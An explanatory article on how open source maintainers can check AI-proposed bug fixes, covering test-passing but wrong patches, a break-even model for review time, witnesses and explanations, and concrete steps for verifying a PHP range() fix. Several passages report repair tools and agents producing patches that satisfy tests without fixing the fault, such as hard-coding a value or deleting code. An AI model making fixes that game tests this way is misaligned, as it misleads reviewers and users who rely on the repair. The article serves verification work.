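# How maintainers can check fixes proposed by AI

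## What is an AI-proposed fix, and why is checking it the bottleneck?

An AI-proposed fix is a software repair written by an AI system. The system starts from a description of a fault, searches the source code for the cause, and edits the code to remove it. Programmers call these edits a patch and read them as a list of lines removed and lines added. The patch usually comes with a diagnosis and some evidence that the repair works. The patch, diagnosis and evidence together make up a fix proposal.

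By Google's count, its CodeMender system contributed 72 security fixes to open source projects between April and October 2025 (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). Anyone may read and reuse open source code and propose changes to it, but each project's maintainers decide which changes to accept and answer for them afterwards. A fix doesn't help users until a maintainer accepts it. Patches are now quick to write, but judging them still takes a person who knows the code, and most projects have few such people.

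### From report to merge

*Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function, a few lines long, that copies the first n characters of one text (the source) into the memory that holds another (the destination). It then returns the number of characters it copied. The function checks that both texts exist, but not how long they are. If a program uses it to copy four characters into a destination with room for three, the function writes past the end of the destination, an error called a buffer overflow, and the program crashes.

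Suppose this function belongs to an open source project and a user reports the crash. Someone first triages the report, deciding whether it is real, how serious it is, and who should act on it. An input that triggers the crash helps a lot, because anyone can run it and see the program fail. Attackers can sometimes use a buffer overflow to take over a program, so this bug may count as a security flaw. If it does, the input is called a proof of concept.

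A developer or an AI system then diagnoses the crash, tracing it to the loop that copies the characters and seeing that nothing stops the loop at the end of the destination. They often also write a reproduction test, which fails on the faulty program and should pass once the fault is gone. A test pairs an input with the output the program should give. Here the input is a request for four characters and a destination with three places, and the expected output is 3.

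Then someone writes the patch and submits it with a description as a pull request, which asks the project to review the patch and consider merging it into the official code. The project's servers build the patched program and run the tests. The reproduction test must now pass, and so must the regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. Companies follow much the same routine. In a survey of automated repair, Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022) describe developers who test a change on its own, submit it, and get it back when it fails the tests of the whole system.

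All of that can run without a human, but the review usually needs one. Zorz explains that most open source projects have a group of vetted contributors who decide which changes to accept. One of them reads the patch, considers whether the diagnosis is right, and perhaps carries out a few checking steps. A checking step is an action with a stated expected result. For example, the reviewer runs the reproduction test without the patch and expects it to fail, then runs it with the patch and expects it to pass. If the reviewer is satisfied, the patch is merged.

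Once maintainers merge a fix, they are responsible for it. An outside contributor can leave the day after the merge, and an AI system has no reputation to lose in the project, so if the fix is wrong, the complaints go to the people who accepted it. A mistake can have serious consequences because the same open source code runs in phones, cars and cloud systems. When a reviewer or an automatic check lets a wrong fix through, it is called a false acceptance, and tests alone do surprisingly little to prevent one.

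### A patch can pass every test and still be wrong

Noller and colleagues give their copying function three tests. Two of them copy three characters between texts that are long enough, and the faulty program already passes both. The third is the four-character request that crashes it. A repair tool whose only aim is to pass the tests could then produce this patch:

```
-  while (++index < n)
+  while (++index < n && index < 3)
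```

The variable `index` is the position of the character that the loop is about to copy, starting from 0. The old line keeps copying while the position is below n. The new line also requires the position to be below 3. With n = 4, the loop copies positions 0, 1 and 2, stops, and returns 3, as the third test requires.

But the number 3 has nothing to do with the bug and just happens to be the right answer in all three tests. Inputs that break the patch are easy to construct, and the last two rows of this table show two.

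| Source | Destination | n | Right result | Result with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOF | COM | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DHT | APP0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| APP0 | DQT | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| any 5 characters | 5 places | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| any 2 characters | 2 places | 3 | 2 | overflow |

The five-character copy worked before the patch, but now the function silently drops the last two characters. The two-character case still overflows. The patch has left part of the original fault in place and added a new one, yet all tests pass on the project's servers.

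Researchers call this a plausible patch, meaning that it builds and passes the available tests, whether or not it is right. A correct patch removes the fault and produces the output the developers intend for every input the program could receive. In the copying example, the test suite covers only three inputs, and the set of possible inputs is, for practical purposes, endless.

A bigger T helps, and a computer can generate thousands of new inputs, but it cannot generate f so easily. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, a 2017 paper on sorting good patches from bad, describes this problem: a newly generated input does not come with a verdict on whether the program's answer to it is right. A crash is easy to judge because it is almost never intended. But when the destination is too small, the copying function could copy what fits and return 3, or refuse and report an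 error, and either would be reasonable. The third test settles which is correct, and without it only the developers would know. The tests that a project's own developers write alongside a fix, called the developer's tests, are therefore worth more than their number suggests, because they record what somebody intended.

A general rule can cover more inputs than any list of tests. For the copying function, the rule would be that the position must stay below the lengths of both the source and the destination. Noller and colleagues describe a tool, ExtractFix, that fills in rules of this kind from templates. A program that satisfies the rule is free of the overflow on every input, but it may still be wrong in other ways. For example, a function that copied nothing and always returned 0 would satisfy the rule.

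So a person has to check the fix. Even researchers often rely on someone reading the code to decide whether a patch is correct. For example, *Smart Contract Repair* (2019), a paper on fixing programs that run on blockchains, counts a patch as correct only after manual analysis.

### From search-based tools to language-model agents

Tools that write patches are older than language models, and they had this trouble from the start. GenProg, one of the best known, treats repair as a search. It first looks for lines that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones, because the fault is probably there. It then makes many variants of the program by deleting, inserting or replacing statements at those lines, using statements copied from elsewhere in the program. It scores the variants, keeps the best, combines them to make new ones, and repeats until a variant passes all the tests or time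 runs out. Patches could be cheap even before language models, as Gao and colleagues cite a cost of eight US dollars for one real defect.

Many of those patches were bad. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, rechecked the patches reported for GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. Most failed the tests they were supposed to pass, and had been accepted because the evaluation software had errors. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) gives the counts for a benchmark of 105 defects and changes in functionality. GenProg and RSRepair each produced correct patches for 2 of them, and AE for 3. The tools also produced patches that passed the tests but were incorrect, for 16 cases with GenProg, 8 with RSRepair and 24 with AE.

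Most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality. If one test crashes in a section of code that no other test needs, deleting that section makes the whole suite pass. A tool named Kali only deletes code, and its patches can pass a suite and then fail the first new test that uses the deleted code.

Later tools tried to choose candidate patches more selectively. Some analyse the program to work out a condition that any repair must satisfy, then build a small patch that meets it. Others, such as Getafix, learn typical repairs from patches that humans wrote. Newer tools use language models. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) sorts 66 systems from January 2022 to April 2026 into four groups. In the first, developers train a model further on repair tasks, which is called fine-tuning. In the second, they focus on the prompt,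 the text and context that the model receives. In the third, the model follows a fixed sequence of steps that a programmer set in advance. In the fourth, called agents, the model itself chooses what to do next, such as opening a file, running a test, or reading the error and trying again.

An agent can do much of what a human developer does between the bug report and the pull request, including writing new tests. Its patches also tend to look like human work, which GenProg's often did not. The counts from GenProg's day are therefore a poor guide to how often a current system is wrong. But Yang and colleagues still list weak test suites, which caused the old failures, among the recurring problems in evaluating these systems, and an agent that stops when the tests pass has the same incomplete target as GenProg.

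### Why review is scarce

In *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, says that a person with an AI tool can generate a pull request in seconds, but reviewing it takes no less work than before. Most of the people who send these pull requests mean well, according to GitHub, but their submissions still add to the review queue.

Developers have little patience for machine-made patches. Noller and colleagues surveyed 103 software practitioners in 2021, and 72% said they would review no more than five patches before losing trust or interest in a repair tool. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but developers still have limited time to review patches.

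The best recent figures on the load on maintainers come from *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers published in October 2026 by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open source. Among the maintainers, 59% said that contributions had grown since generative AI arrived, as did 69% of those in projects with more than 50 contributors. Respondents estimated that about 25% of incoming pull requests were "AI slop", low-quality work that people produce in bulk with AI. For the large projects, the estimate was 31%.

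These numbers should be treated with some caution. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, points out that the foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social channels and through partners, including Red Hat, the software company that sponsored the work. Maintainers with a grievance may well have been quicker to answer. The 25% is also an estimate by 111 people, not a count of pull requests. The direction is easier to believe than the exact share, and it fits with other evidence. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) traced pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop and found that their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026.

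In the large projects, 64% of maintainers said reviews now take longer. Carter, who leads the foundation's research, writes in a blog post on the findings that one reason is that more submissions look clean at first glance but lack proper testing or do not fit the design of the surrounding code. It takes a reviewer a minute to deal with a patch that looks sloppy, but the copying patch with its `index < 3` looks tidy, so the reviewer has to think about it.

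Burnout was the most common worry about AI-assisted work among maintainers of large projects, at 63%, with the quality of contributions at 60%. The sample is too small for a three-point gap to really establish an order, but the figures suggest that these maintainers now worry about burnout roughly as much as quality. Maintainers of smaller projects still worry most about quality, according to Zorz in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026).

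The survey suggests that big projects cope worse, even though they have more people to share the work. Part of the reason may be that reviewers have to understand the program, and a large program takes a long time to understand. Gao and colleagues cite Fred Brooks's rule that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because newcomers face the same difficulty. Money is also short. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects run on volunteers and sponsorship, took in about $2.4 million in 2024.

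Many projects have little in place to reduce the work of checking AI-proposed fixes. Of the 119 people who answered a question about rules, 35% said their project formally permits AI-assisted work and 10% said it bans it. Another 23% were planning a policy, and 32% had neither a policy nor a plan for one. About a quarter of projects have no way of verifying AI-assisted contributions. Six in ten contributors say they review AI-written code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, but a maintainer cannot tell from a pull request whether the contributor did so, and about one in five contributors never mention that they used AI.

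Better AI may improve the reports maintainers receive without reducing their number. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, said the project was overwhelmed by slop in its security reports. Zorz writes that by April 2026 the slop had stopped, and curl was receiving a growing number of very good reports, nearly all made with AI. Each good report also needs someone to judge it and, if it is right, a fix that someone has to review.

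Three in four maintainers use AI themselves to help vet contributions, mostly to summarise changes or look for logic errors. People who use AI estimate that it cuts their reviewing time by more than 40%. Even if those estimates are right, a 40% saving on each pull request is cancelled out once the number of pull requests grows by two thirds.

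## When does checking a proposed fix cost less than writing one?

A maintainer who receives a fix proposal can review it, or can set it aside and write the fix by hand. Reviewing is the better choice if it takes less time on average, counting the time that people later lose to wrong fixes that got through. Five quantities decide the matter:

- *p* is the chance that the proposal is correct.
- *w* is the time it takes to write the fix by hand.
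- *r* is the time it takes to review the proposal.
- *a* is the chance that the reviewer accepts the proposal if it is wrong.
- *L* is the full cost of merging a wrong fix, in the same unit of time. It covers finding the fault again, undoing the merge, helping affected users and writing the right fix.

### The break-even rule

Assume for now that the reviewer accepts every correct proposal. The review takes *r* minutes whatever happens. If the proposal is correct, there is nothing more to pay. If it is wrong and the reviewer notices, someone writes the fix by hand, which takes *w*. If it is wrong and the reviewer misses it, the cost is *L*. The expected total is therefore:

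```
r + (1 − p)·(1 − a)·w + (1 − p)·a·L
```

Ignoring the proposal costs *w*. Reviewing pays when the expected total is below *w*, which rearranges to:

```
r < p·w − (1 − p)·a·(L − w)
```

The term p·w is the writing time that correct proposals save. The other term is the expected damage from wrong proposals that reviewers accept. Subtracting the second from the first gives the longest a review can take and still be worthwhile.

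Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all proposals are correct, a fix takes 60 minutes to write by hand, and a wrong merge wastes 600 minutes. If the reviewer accepts one in ten of the wrong proposals, the average saving in writing time is 30 minutes per proposal and the expected loss from wrong merges is 0.5 × 0.1 × (600 − 60) = 27 minutes, so checking saves time only if it takes less than 3 minutes. If the reviewer accepts one in fifty, the expected loss falls to 5.4 minutes and the limit rises to 24.6 minutes.

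A step that lengthens the review can therefore save time. Suppose a reviewer reads each patch for 8 minutes and misses one wrong patch in ten. The expected total is 65 minutes, which is worse than ignoring the proposal. Now suppose the reviewer also spends ten minutes on a check, such as running the patched function on inputs nobody has tried, and this cuts the misses to one in fifty. The review now takes 18 minutes, but the expected total drops to 53.4 minutes because the extra ten minutes prevent 21.6 minutes of damage on average.

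In general, an extra step saves time overall when it takes less time than (1 − p) × (the reduction in *a*) × (L − w). The table uses the same invented times and varies the chance that a proposal is correct.

| Chance that the proposal is correct | Longest review that pays, a = 0.1 | Longest review that pays, a = 0.02 | Damage prevented by cutting a from 0.1 to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 3.4 min | 34.6 min |
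| 50% | 3 min | 24.6 min | 21.6 min |
| 80% | 37.2 min | 45.8 min | 8.6 min |
| 95% | 54.3 min | 56.5 min | 2.2 min |

When 95% of proposals are correct, the ten-minute step takes far more time than it saves. When only 20% are correct, the step prevents a lot of damage, but the maintainer would do better to ignore the proposals, because even the careful review would have to take no more than 3.4 minutes to be worthwhile. The step also loses time when a wrong merge is quick to undo. If *L* is 100 minutes and half the proposals are correct, the step prevents only 1.6 minutes of damage. A step that doesn't change *a*, such as rerunning tests that the project's servers have already run, takes time without preventing any damage.

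Even a perfect check saves time on average only if it takes less than p·w, where p is the probability that the proposed fix is right and w is the time it takes to write one. If a one-line fix takes five minutes to write and the proposal has even odds of being right, the limit is two and a half minutes.

### What measurements exist

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler version of the rule for deciding when a programming assistant should display suggested code. It compares the expected time to check and edit the suggestion with the time to write the code, and leaves out the consequences of accepting wrong code. Apart from editing and waiting time, this is the same as setting *a* to zero, which leaves r < p·w.

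Even *r* was hard to predict. Their best estimator explained only 13% of the variation in how long programmers took to check a suggestion. Programmers also often keep checking a suggestion after clicking "accept". In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), counting those later checks raised the average checking time by 78%, even for suggestions that the programmer had thought about before accepting.

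*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, provides numbers for the same simplified rule. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109, so reviewing saves time only if at least 27% of attempts are good enough. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to a human professional's in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5's in 39%. If we use those rates as a proxy for *p*, an expert who reviews one attempt and redoes the task if it fails would work at 0.87 times the normal speed with GPT-4o and 1.12 times with GPT-5.

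Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The calculation also leaves out catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5's advantage is about 44 minutes per task. If experts accepted 5% of its bad results and each took 31 hours to fix, that advantage would disappear.

### How long a review should take

The rule treats *r* and *a* as separate numbers, but a reviewer who looks longer usually misses less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, connects them with a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. If a fault that is present takes *k* minutes to find on average, the chance of still having missed it after *r* minutes is e^(−r/k). The first minutes of a review then do the most good, and the reviewer should stop when one more minute would prevent less than a minute of damage. In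 the notation used here, that happens at:

```
r = k·ln((1 − p)·(L − w) / k)
```

With the invented figures from before, a probability *p* of 0.5 that the proposal is right, and a *k* of five minutes, the best review takes about 20 minutes and misses 1.9% of wrong fixes. It saves 5 minutes compared with writing the fix by hand. If better tools or evidence halve *k*, the best review takes 12 minutes and the saving grows to 16 minutes. If *k* stays at five minutes but a better AI system raises *p* to 0.8, the saving grows to 28 minutes.

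The second option saves more time, but the share of all proposals that end up as wrong merges stays at 0.93% because the reviewer checks less when the system is better. Halving *k* halves that share. Lijo derives this as a general result. Until the AI is good enough that checking is no longer worthwhile, a more accurate model speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the share of wrong merges, whereas easier checking does. The exact figures depend on the search formula, which may fit code review badly. For example, a reviewer who does not understand the module could spend an hour on it and find nothing.

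In the example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.93% of proposals are wrong. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below this threshold, a project would have to check about 320 proposals of the same kind and find every one correct.

A reviewer also acts on a belief about *p* that may be wrong. Lijo tested this with an AI model that checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the model let no wrong figure through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let 9 briefs through with a wrong figure. By the time values in the instructions, understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking and caused 135 minutes of damage per brief. The experiment involved no people or code, but a maintainer who has heard that a tool is nearly always right could easily make the same mistake.

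### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers sometimes reject correct fixes. If they reject a share *b* of them, the longest worthwhile review shrinks by p·b·w. In the example, rejecting one correct fix in five lowers the limit by 6 minutes, from 24.6 to 18.6. A checking step can cause such rejections, for example when a test that fails at random fails on a correct fix. A step that catches more wrong fixes may therefore still not be worth adding.

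The rule also values every minute equally, though a maintainer's attention is limited. A maintainer with one free hour and twenty waiting proposals should not review everything that passes the break-even test, because a review that saves five minutes may replace one that saves thirty. It makes more sense to start with the proposals that are expected to save the most time per minute of review.

Users bear much of *L*, so a maintainer who counts only their own time will check less than users would want. Reviewing a proposal saves *w* only if somebody would otherwise have written the fix. If nobody planned to repair the bug, the review is extra work, and the maintainer has to weigh it against what the repair is worth to users.

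Finally, the rule leaves out two benefits of reviewing. Reviewing teaches the reviewer the code, which may make the next bug quicker to fix, and even a wrong proposal can include something useful, such as a reproduction test that makes the right fix quicker to write. But writing a fix by hand also teaches the code, probably more thoroughly, so it is unclear whether counting these effects would favor reviewing or writing.

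### Answers that come with their own evidence

For some computing problems, there is a checking step that takes almost no time and lets no wrong answer through. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return a witness with every answer, which is evidence the user can use to confirm that the particular answer is right. The user, or a small separate program called a checker, examines the witness, so the user doesn't have to trust the program that produced it.

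The first example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. The program must decide whether every point can be coloured red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. If such a colouring exists, it is the witness, and the checker goes through the lines one by one. If not, the program has to show that no colouring works, and there may be astronomically many to rule out.

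An odd cycle, which is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, shows that a graph can't be coloured with two colours so that joined points always differ. For example, five points A, B, C, D and E might each be joined to the next, with E joined back to A. If A is red, then B must be green, C red, D green and E red. But E and A are joined, so they can't both be red, and starting with green fails in the same way. These five points rule out every two-colouring, however large the rest of the graph is. The checker only has to confirm that the lines exist, form a loop and are odd in number. The user doesn't need to know why every graph that can't be coloured with two colours contains such a loop, or how the program found this one.

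Mehlhorn and Näher, two of the paper's four authors, came to the idea through a bug. Their software library LEDA included a program that decided whether a graph can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph for which the program had answered no, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The drawing, a witness, proved immediately that the program was wrong, but finding the bug took them some days. The algorithm was known to be correct, but the programmer had implemented it incorrectly. They later changed the program so that it gave evidence for both yes and no answers.

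In the break-even rule, a witness brings *a* close to zero and keeps *r* small, even if the program that found the answer is huge and unreliable. But not every patch comes with a witness.

A single input that produces a wrong result proves that a patch is wrong. For the `index < 3` patch, the two-character text that still overflows is such an input. Most bug fixes have no comparable proof that they are right, for two reasons.

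The first reason is that a witness of this kind certifies one answer to one input, whereas a patch changes a program that has to behave properly on every input it may receive. A reproduction test that now passes covers only one of those inputs. The second reason is that a checker needs an exact statement of what counts as a right answer. One sentence is enough for two-colouring, but nobody has written such a statement for most software, including the copying function.

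McConnell and colleagues prove that practically any program can, in a weak sense, be turned into one that returns witnesses. But their construction starts from a formal proof that the program is correct, which a typical patch lacks. If developers have stated exactly what the code must do, a machine-checked proof that it does so can serve as the witness.

### Do explanations help?

Proposed fixes usually include explanations, which AI systems produce easily. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person decide whether to follow an AI's advice only to the extent that it lets them verify it. Fok and Weld were trying to account for many experiments in which explanations had failed to improve decisions and had sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

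Their main example is a maze. If an AI system reports only that there is a way through, a person must either trust it blindly or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the person can trace it and catch any mistake within seconds. The route works like a witness that a way through exists, but a route that runs into a wall doesn't show that the maze has no exit.

Most explanations that researchers had tested instead described how the system reached its answer, for instance by highlighting the words in a film review that weighed most in judging it positive. Fok and Weld argue that the system may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, which leads the person to accept it, or a bad reason for a right answer, which leads the person to reject it. Even if the person doesn't reject the right answer, they still have to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

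They tabulated 29 experimental results to find where a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. This happened in all five results with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, without an explanation. This pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because they decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the outcomes had been published.

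The same distinction applies to patches. An AI system might describe the `index < 3` patch by writing that the loop ran past the end of the destination and now has a limit. This is true, but it would also be true of a correct patch, so it doesn't help the reviewer tell whether this one is correct. A one-line test that copying five characters into five places returns 5 takes a moment to run, and the patch fails it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) later found something similar for mathematics and factual questions. Rewording a model's justification did not help raters spot wrong answers, but adding outside information, such as the results of a fact-check, did.

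Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation can be useful without being verifiable. They reason that an ideal reasoner who can already see all the facts of a case would learn nothing new from an explanation computed from those facts and the AI's answer. When explanations help, then, it is because people overlook or misuse information they already have. An explanation can correct this without confirming the answer, for example by indicating that the system is unreliable on cases of this type. Similarly, a note in a proposed fix that nobody has run the patch on Windows would not verify the patch, but it would help the reviewer decide what to check next.

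The theoretical point seems right, and it makes the word "only" in Fok and Weld's claim too strong. The experimental support is weaker. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may have had little to do with what the explanation contained. Guo and colleagues also asked whether people did better with an explanation than without one, while Fok and Weld asked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. An explanation can help people without making the pair more accurate than the better of the two working alone.

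Fok and Weld limit their claim to single, isolated decisions. They accept that explanations that don't help people verify an answer may still help them debug or audit an AI system, learn about a task, or understand better over time what the system can do. A maintainer who sees dozens of proposals from the same system is partly learning what it can do. An explanation of how the system arrived at one patch may do little to show whether that patch is correct, but still improve the maintainer's estimate of *p* for the next one.

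## Which steps let a maintainer test a fix by running it?

A maintainer can test most proposed fixes in six steps: build the program, trigger the fault in the original code, apply the patch and check that the fault disappears, revert the patch and check that the fault returns, run the regression tests, and try inputs similar to the one that failed. The order matters because later results are hard to interpret without the earlier ones. For example, if the fault never appeared in the original code, its absence from the patched code doesn't show that the patch fixed it.

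Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, describe a bug for which only the last step distinguishes a correct patch from an incorrect one. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests.

### The PHP range() bug

PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, has a `range()` function that lists the values between two boundaries. For example, `range(1, 4)` returns 1, 2, 3 and 4, and `range('a', 'e')` returns the letters a to e. Bug GH-13094 made the function crash on certain mixtures of types.

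Internally, PHP labels each value with a number for its type: 5 for a float (a number with a decimal point), 6 for a string (a piece of text) and 7 for an array (a list). When at least one boundary had a label of 6 or more, the faulty code applied this condition:

```
if (start_type + end_type < 2 * IS_STRING)
```

The label `IS_STRING` stands for 6. If the two labels added up to less than 12, the code treated both boundaries as numbers, and otherwise as strings. The labels of two strings add up to 12, as the programmer intended, but so do the labels of a float and an array. In that case, the program read the float as the memory address of some text. Le and colleagues give the crashing call as `range(9.9, [])`, where `[]` is an empty array.

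PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check for boundaries that aren't strings. Le and colleagues compare the developers' patch with a more defensive one, which keeps the sum but adds a check just before the dangerous read that stops the function with a `ValueError` if either boundary is not a string. The defensive patch produces an error for `range(9.9, '0')`, though a reviewer who worries about security might prefer it. PHP lets callers mix numbers with strings that contain numbers, so this call should count down from 9.9, as it does with the developers' patch.

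### The commands

A maintainer could tell the two patches apart by running commands like these in a copy of PHP's source code. The official fix came out in PHP 8.3.3, so the check starts from 8.3.2.

```
git checkout php-8.3.2
./buildconf --force && ./configure --disable-all && make -j8
sh check.sh                                    # original

git apply --exclude='*.phpt' fix.patch && make -j8
sh check.sh                                    # patched
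NO_INTERACTION=1 make test TESTS=ext/standard/tests/array

git apply -R --exclude='*.phpt' fix.patch && make -j8
sh check.sh                                    # reverted
```

The regression tests run before the revert here, which saves a rebuild. The file `check.sh` makes three calls and prints how each one ended:

```
for call in "range('a', 'e')" "range(9.9, [])" "range(9.9, '0')"
do
  sapi/cli/php -n -r "echo implode(' ', $call), PHP_EOL;"
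  echo "exit code $?"
done
```

| Call | Original and reverted | Developers' patch | Defensive patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range('a', 'e')` | a b c d e | a b c d e | a b c d e |
| `range(9.9, [])` | crash, or TypeError (sources differ) | TypeError | an error, no crash |
| `range(9.9, '0')` | crash | 9.9 8.9 7.9 6.9 5.9 4.9 3.9 2.9 1.9 0.9 | ValueError |

The check has to distinguish exit code 139, which on Linux means that the program crashed, from 255, which means that PHP stopped in an orderly way with an error. Le and colleagues write their scripts so that only the crash in question counts as a reproduction, because a working program may also exit with an error code when it rejects bad input.

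### Building and reproducing the fault

A successful build shows that the edited code compiles and links. Nearly every wrong fix also builds, including the `index < 3` patch to the copying function. Building takes almost no human time if somebody has written down the commands. A first build of PHP takes a few minutes, and after a small patch the computer recompiles only the files that changed.

Reproducing the fault tests the report but not the patch. It shows that the fault exists, that the maintainer's set-up can trigger it, and what it looks like. The PHP example shows why this is worth doing even when a report seems clear. The release notes for PHP 8.3.3, reprinted by Linux Compatible, list `range(9.9, '0')` as the crashing call, not the call with the array. According to PHP's 8.3 migration notes, using an array as a boundary produces a `TypeError`, which is an orderly error rather than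 a crash.

The release notes are probably right. If '0' had the usual label for a string, its label and the float's would add up to 11, and the code would never reach the check that the defensive patch adds. The patch can only reject `range(9.9, '0')` if the function internally gives a one-digit string a higher label, such as the array's 7, and in that case the original code would crash on it. A maintainer can check this in seconds by running `range(9.9, '0')` and `range(9.9, [])` on the original build. If the array call produces an ordinary error there instead of a crash, it can't serve as a proof of concept, and "no crash on `range(9.9, [])`" is not evidence that a proposed fix works.

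When a reported fault doesn't appear in a test, the report may be wrong or the set-up may be unsuitable. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these outcomes. Its system, BugStone-E2E, searches code for flaws like those in past security advisories and then tries to trigger them. Of the 2,125 suspected flaws it examined at this stage, 644 gave a visible sign such as a crash, and it rejected 1,099. For the remaining 382, it had an argument that the flaw was reachable but found no sign of it at run time. Another 808 were still waiting for a test, and the paper does not count them as harmless.

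### Applying and reverting the patch

The crash should disappear when the maintainer applies the patch and return when they remove it. Removing the patch helps check that it stopped the crash, because an agent may also have changed a setting or installed another version of a library between the runs before and after the patch was applied. If the crash doesn't return, something other than the patch stopped it.

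Reverting the patch can't by itself keep a broken build from passing as a repair, although Wu and colleagues write that the revert also serves this purpose. A patch that stops the program from starting makes the crash disappear, and removing the patch brings the crash back, so all three runs give the same results as they would for a real fix. The maintainer therefore has to check separately that the build succeeds. `check.sh` calls `range('a', 'e')` for a similar reason. The call should print the same five letters every time, and it would fail if somebody had deleted `range()` instead of fixing it.

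Some faults appear only in some runs, for instance when two parts of a program compete for the same memory. Le and colleagues run each proof of concept ten times and accept the patch only if no run crashes. If an unrepaired fault appears in 30% of runs, the chance of ten clean runs is about 3%. If it appears in 10% of runs, the chance is 35%, and it takes 29 clean runs to bring it below 5%. A maintainer can run the original program several times to estimate roughly how often the fault appears, and use that to decide how many clean runs to require.

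BugStone-E2E also writes patches. Wu and colleagues applied the before, after and revert check to patches for 23 of its findings, and all 23 passed. The patches were small, with a median of eight changed lines, and 21 of them changed only one file. This evidence is limited because only 11 of the findings came from an independent codebase, OpenAI's library for Python programs, while the other 12 came from two exercises. Even if the results are accurate and the sample is representative, 23 passes out of 23 can't rule out a true failure rate of up to about 12%.

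The check shows only that a patch blocks the demonstrated input. Wu and colleagues say that passing it doesn't establish that a repair is complete, leaves other behaviour intact, or would satisfy a maintainer. Both `range()` patches would pass. The check takes two more runs of the input and two small rebuilds, which a script can do unattended.

### Running the regression tests

Regression tests show whether a patch preserves the behaviour that earlier developers thought to record. A failure usually means that the patch broke something or that an old test needs a deliberate change. A maintainer learns much less from a pass. In an experiment by Le and colleagues, three generations of Claude models wrote patches for the same 112 bugs, and between 94.6% and 97.3% of the patches passed the regression tests. The oldest model had the highest pass rate, but 22.3% of its patches didn't stop the reported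 crash. At least 19.6% of its patches must therefore have passed every regression test without stopping the crash.

The defensive `range()` patch passes this step because no existing test mixed a float with a one-digit string. With such a test, the bug would probably have been found earlier. Gaps like this are common around bugs, since a fault that the tests cover rarely reaches users.

Running the test suite usually takes more machine time than any other step. Le and colleagues included only projects that could build and run their tests in under half an hour, so their experience may not apply to very large ones. Maintainers spend almost no time on this step when every test passes and the project's servers run the suite anyway. They spend more when a test fails at random and somebody has to find out whether the patch caused the failure.

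### Trying inputs close to the fault

In the final step, the maintainer checks whether the patched program gives the right answer on inputs that resemble the failing one. PHP's developers added a test to their own fix that calls `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the result with an exact list. Their patch passes this test, but the defensive patch fails it. Across the bugs Le and colleagues collected, about a third of the crash-stopping patches from the newest model they tried failed such tests.

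A maintainer who reviews a fix for a new bug usually has no test of this kind and must work out the expected answer, which in this case can be done from the documentation. According to PHP's *Define proper semantics for range() function*, a design document for the language, the function reads both boundaries as numbers if one of them is a string digit. The results are floats if either boundary is a float, according to the reference site PHP.Watch. The expected answer is therefore ten values, counting down from 9.9 to 0.9 in steps of 1 without going below 0.

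The call and its expected result fit into a test file in PHP's own format:

```
--TEST--
range() accepts a float and a one-digit string
--FILE--
<?php
echo implode(' ', range(9.9, '0'));
?>
--EXPECT--
9.9 8.9 7.9 6.9 5.9 4.9 3.9 2.9 1.9 0.9
```

PHP's real tests can be just as short. Debian's *range_bug72017.phpt*, a copy of the test for an older `range()` bug, is 239 bytes and contains one call and its exact output. A maintainer can read such a file in a few seconds, run it, and keep it as a regression test after the merge.

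To choose among the nearby inputs, a maintainer can look for legitimate ones that the new code would reject. The defensive patch rejects any pair that reaches its check and isn't two strings, so `range(9.9, '0')` is an obvious input to try. The maintainer can also change one feature of the failing input at a time, such as the order of the boundaries. For example, `range('0', 9.9)` should count up from 0 to 9. For the copying function, the maintainer would try a destination exactly as long as the text, then one place shorter and one place longer.

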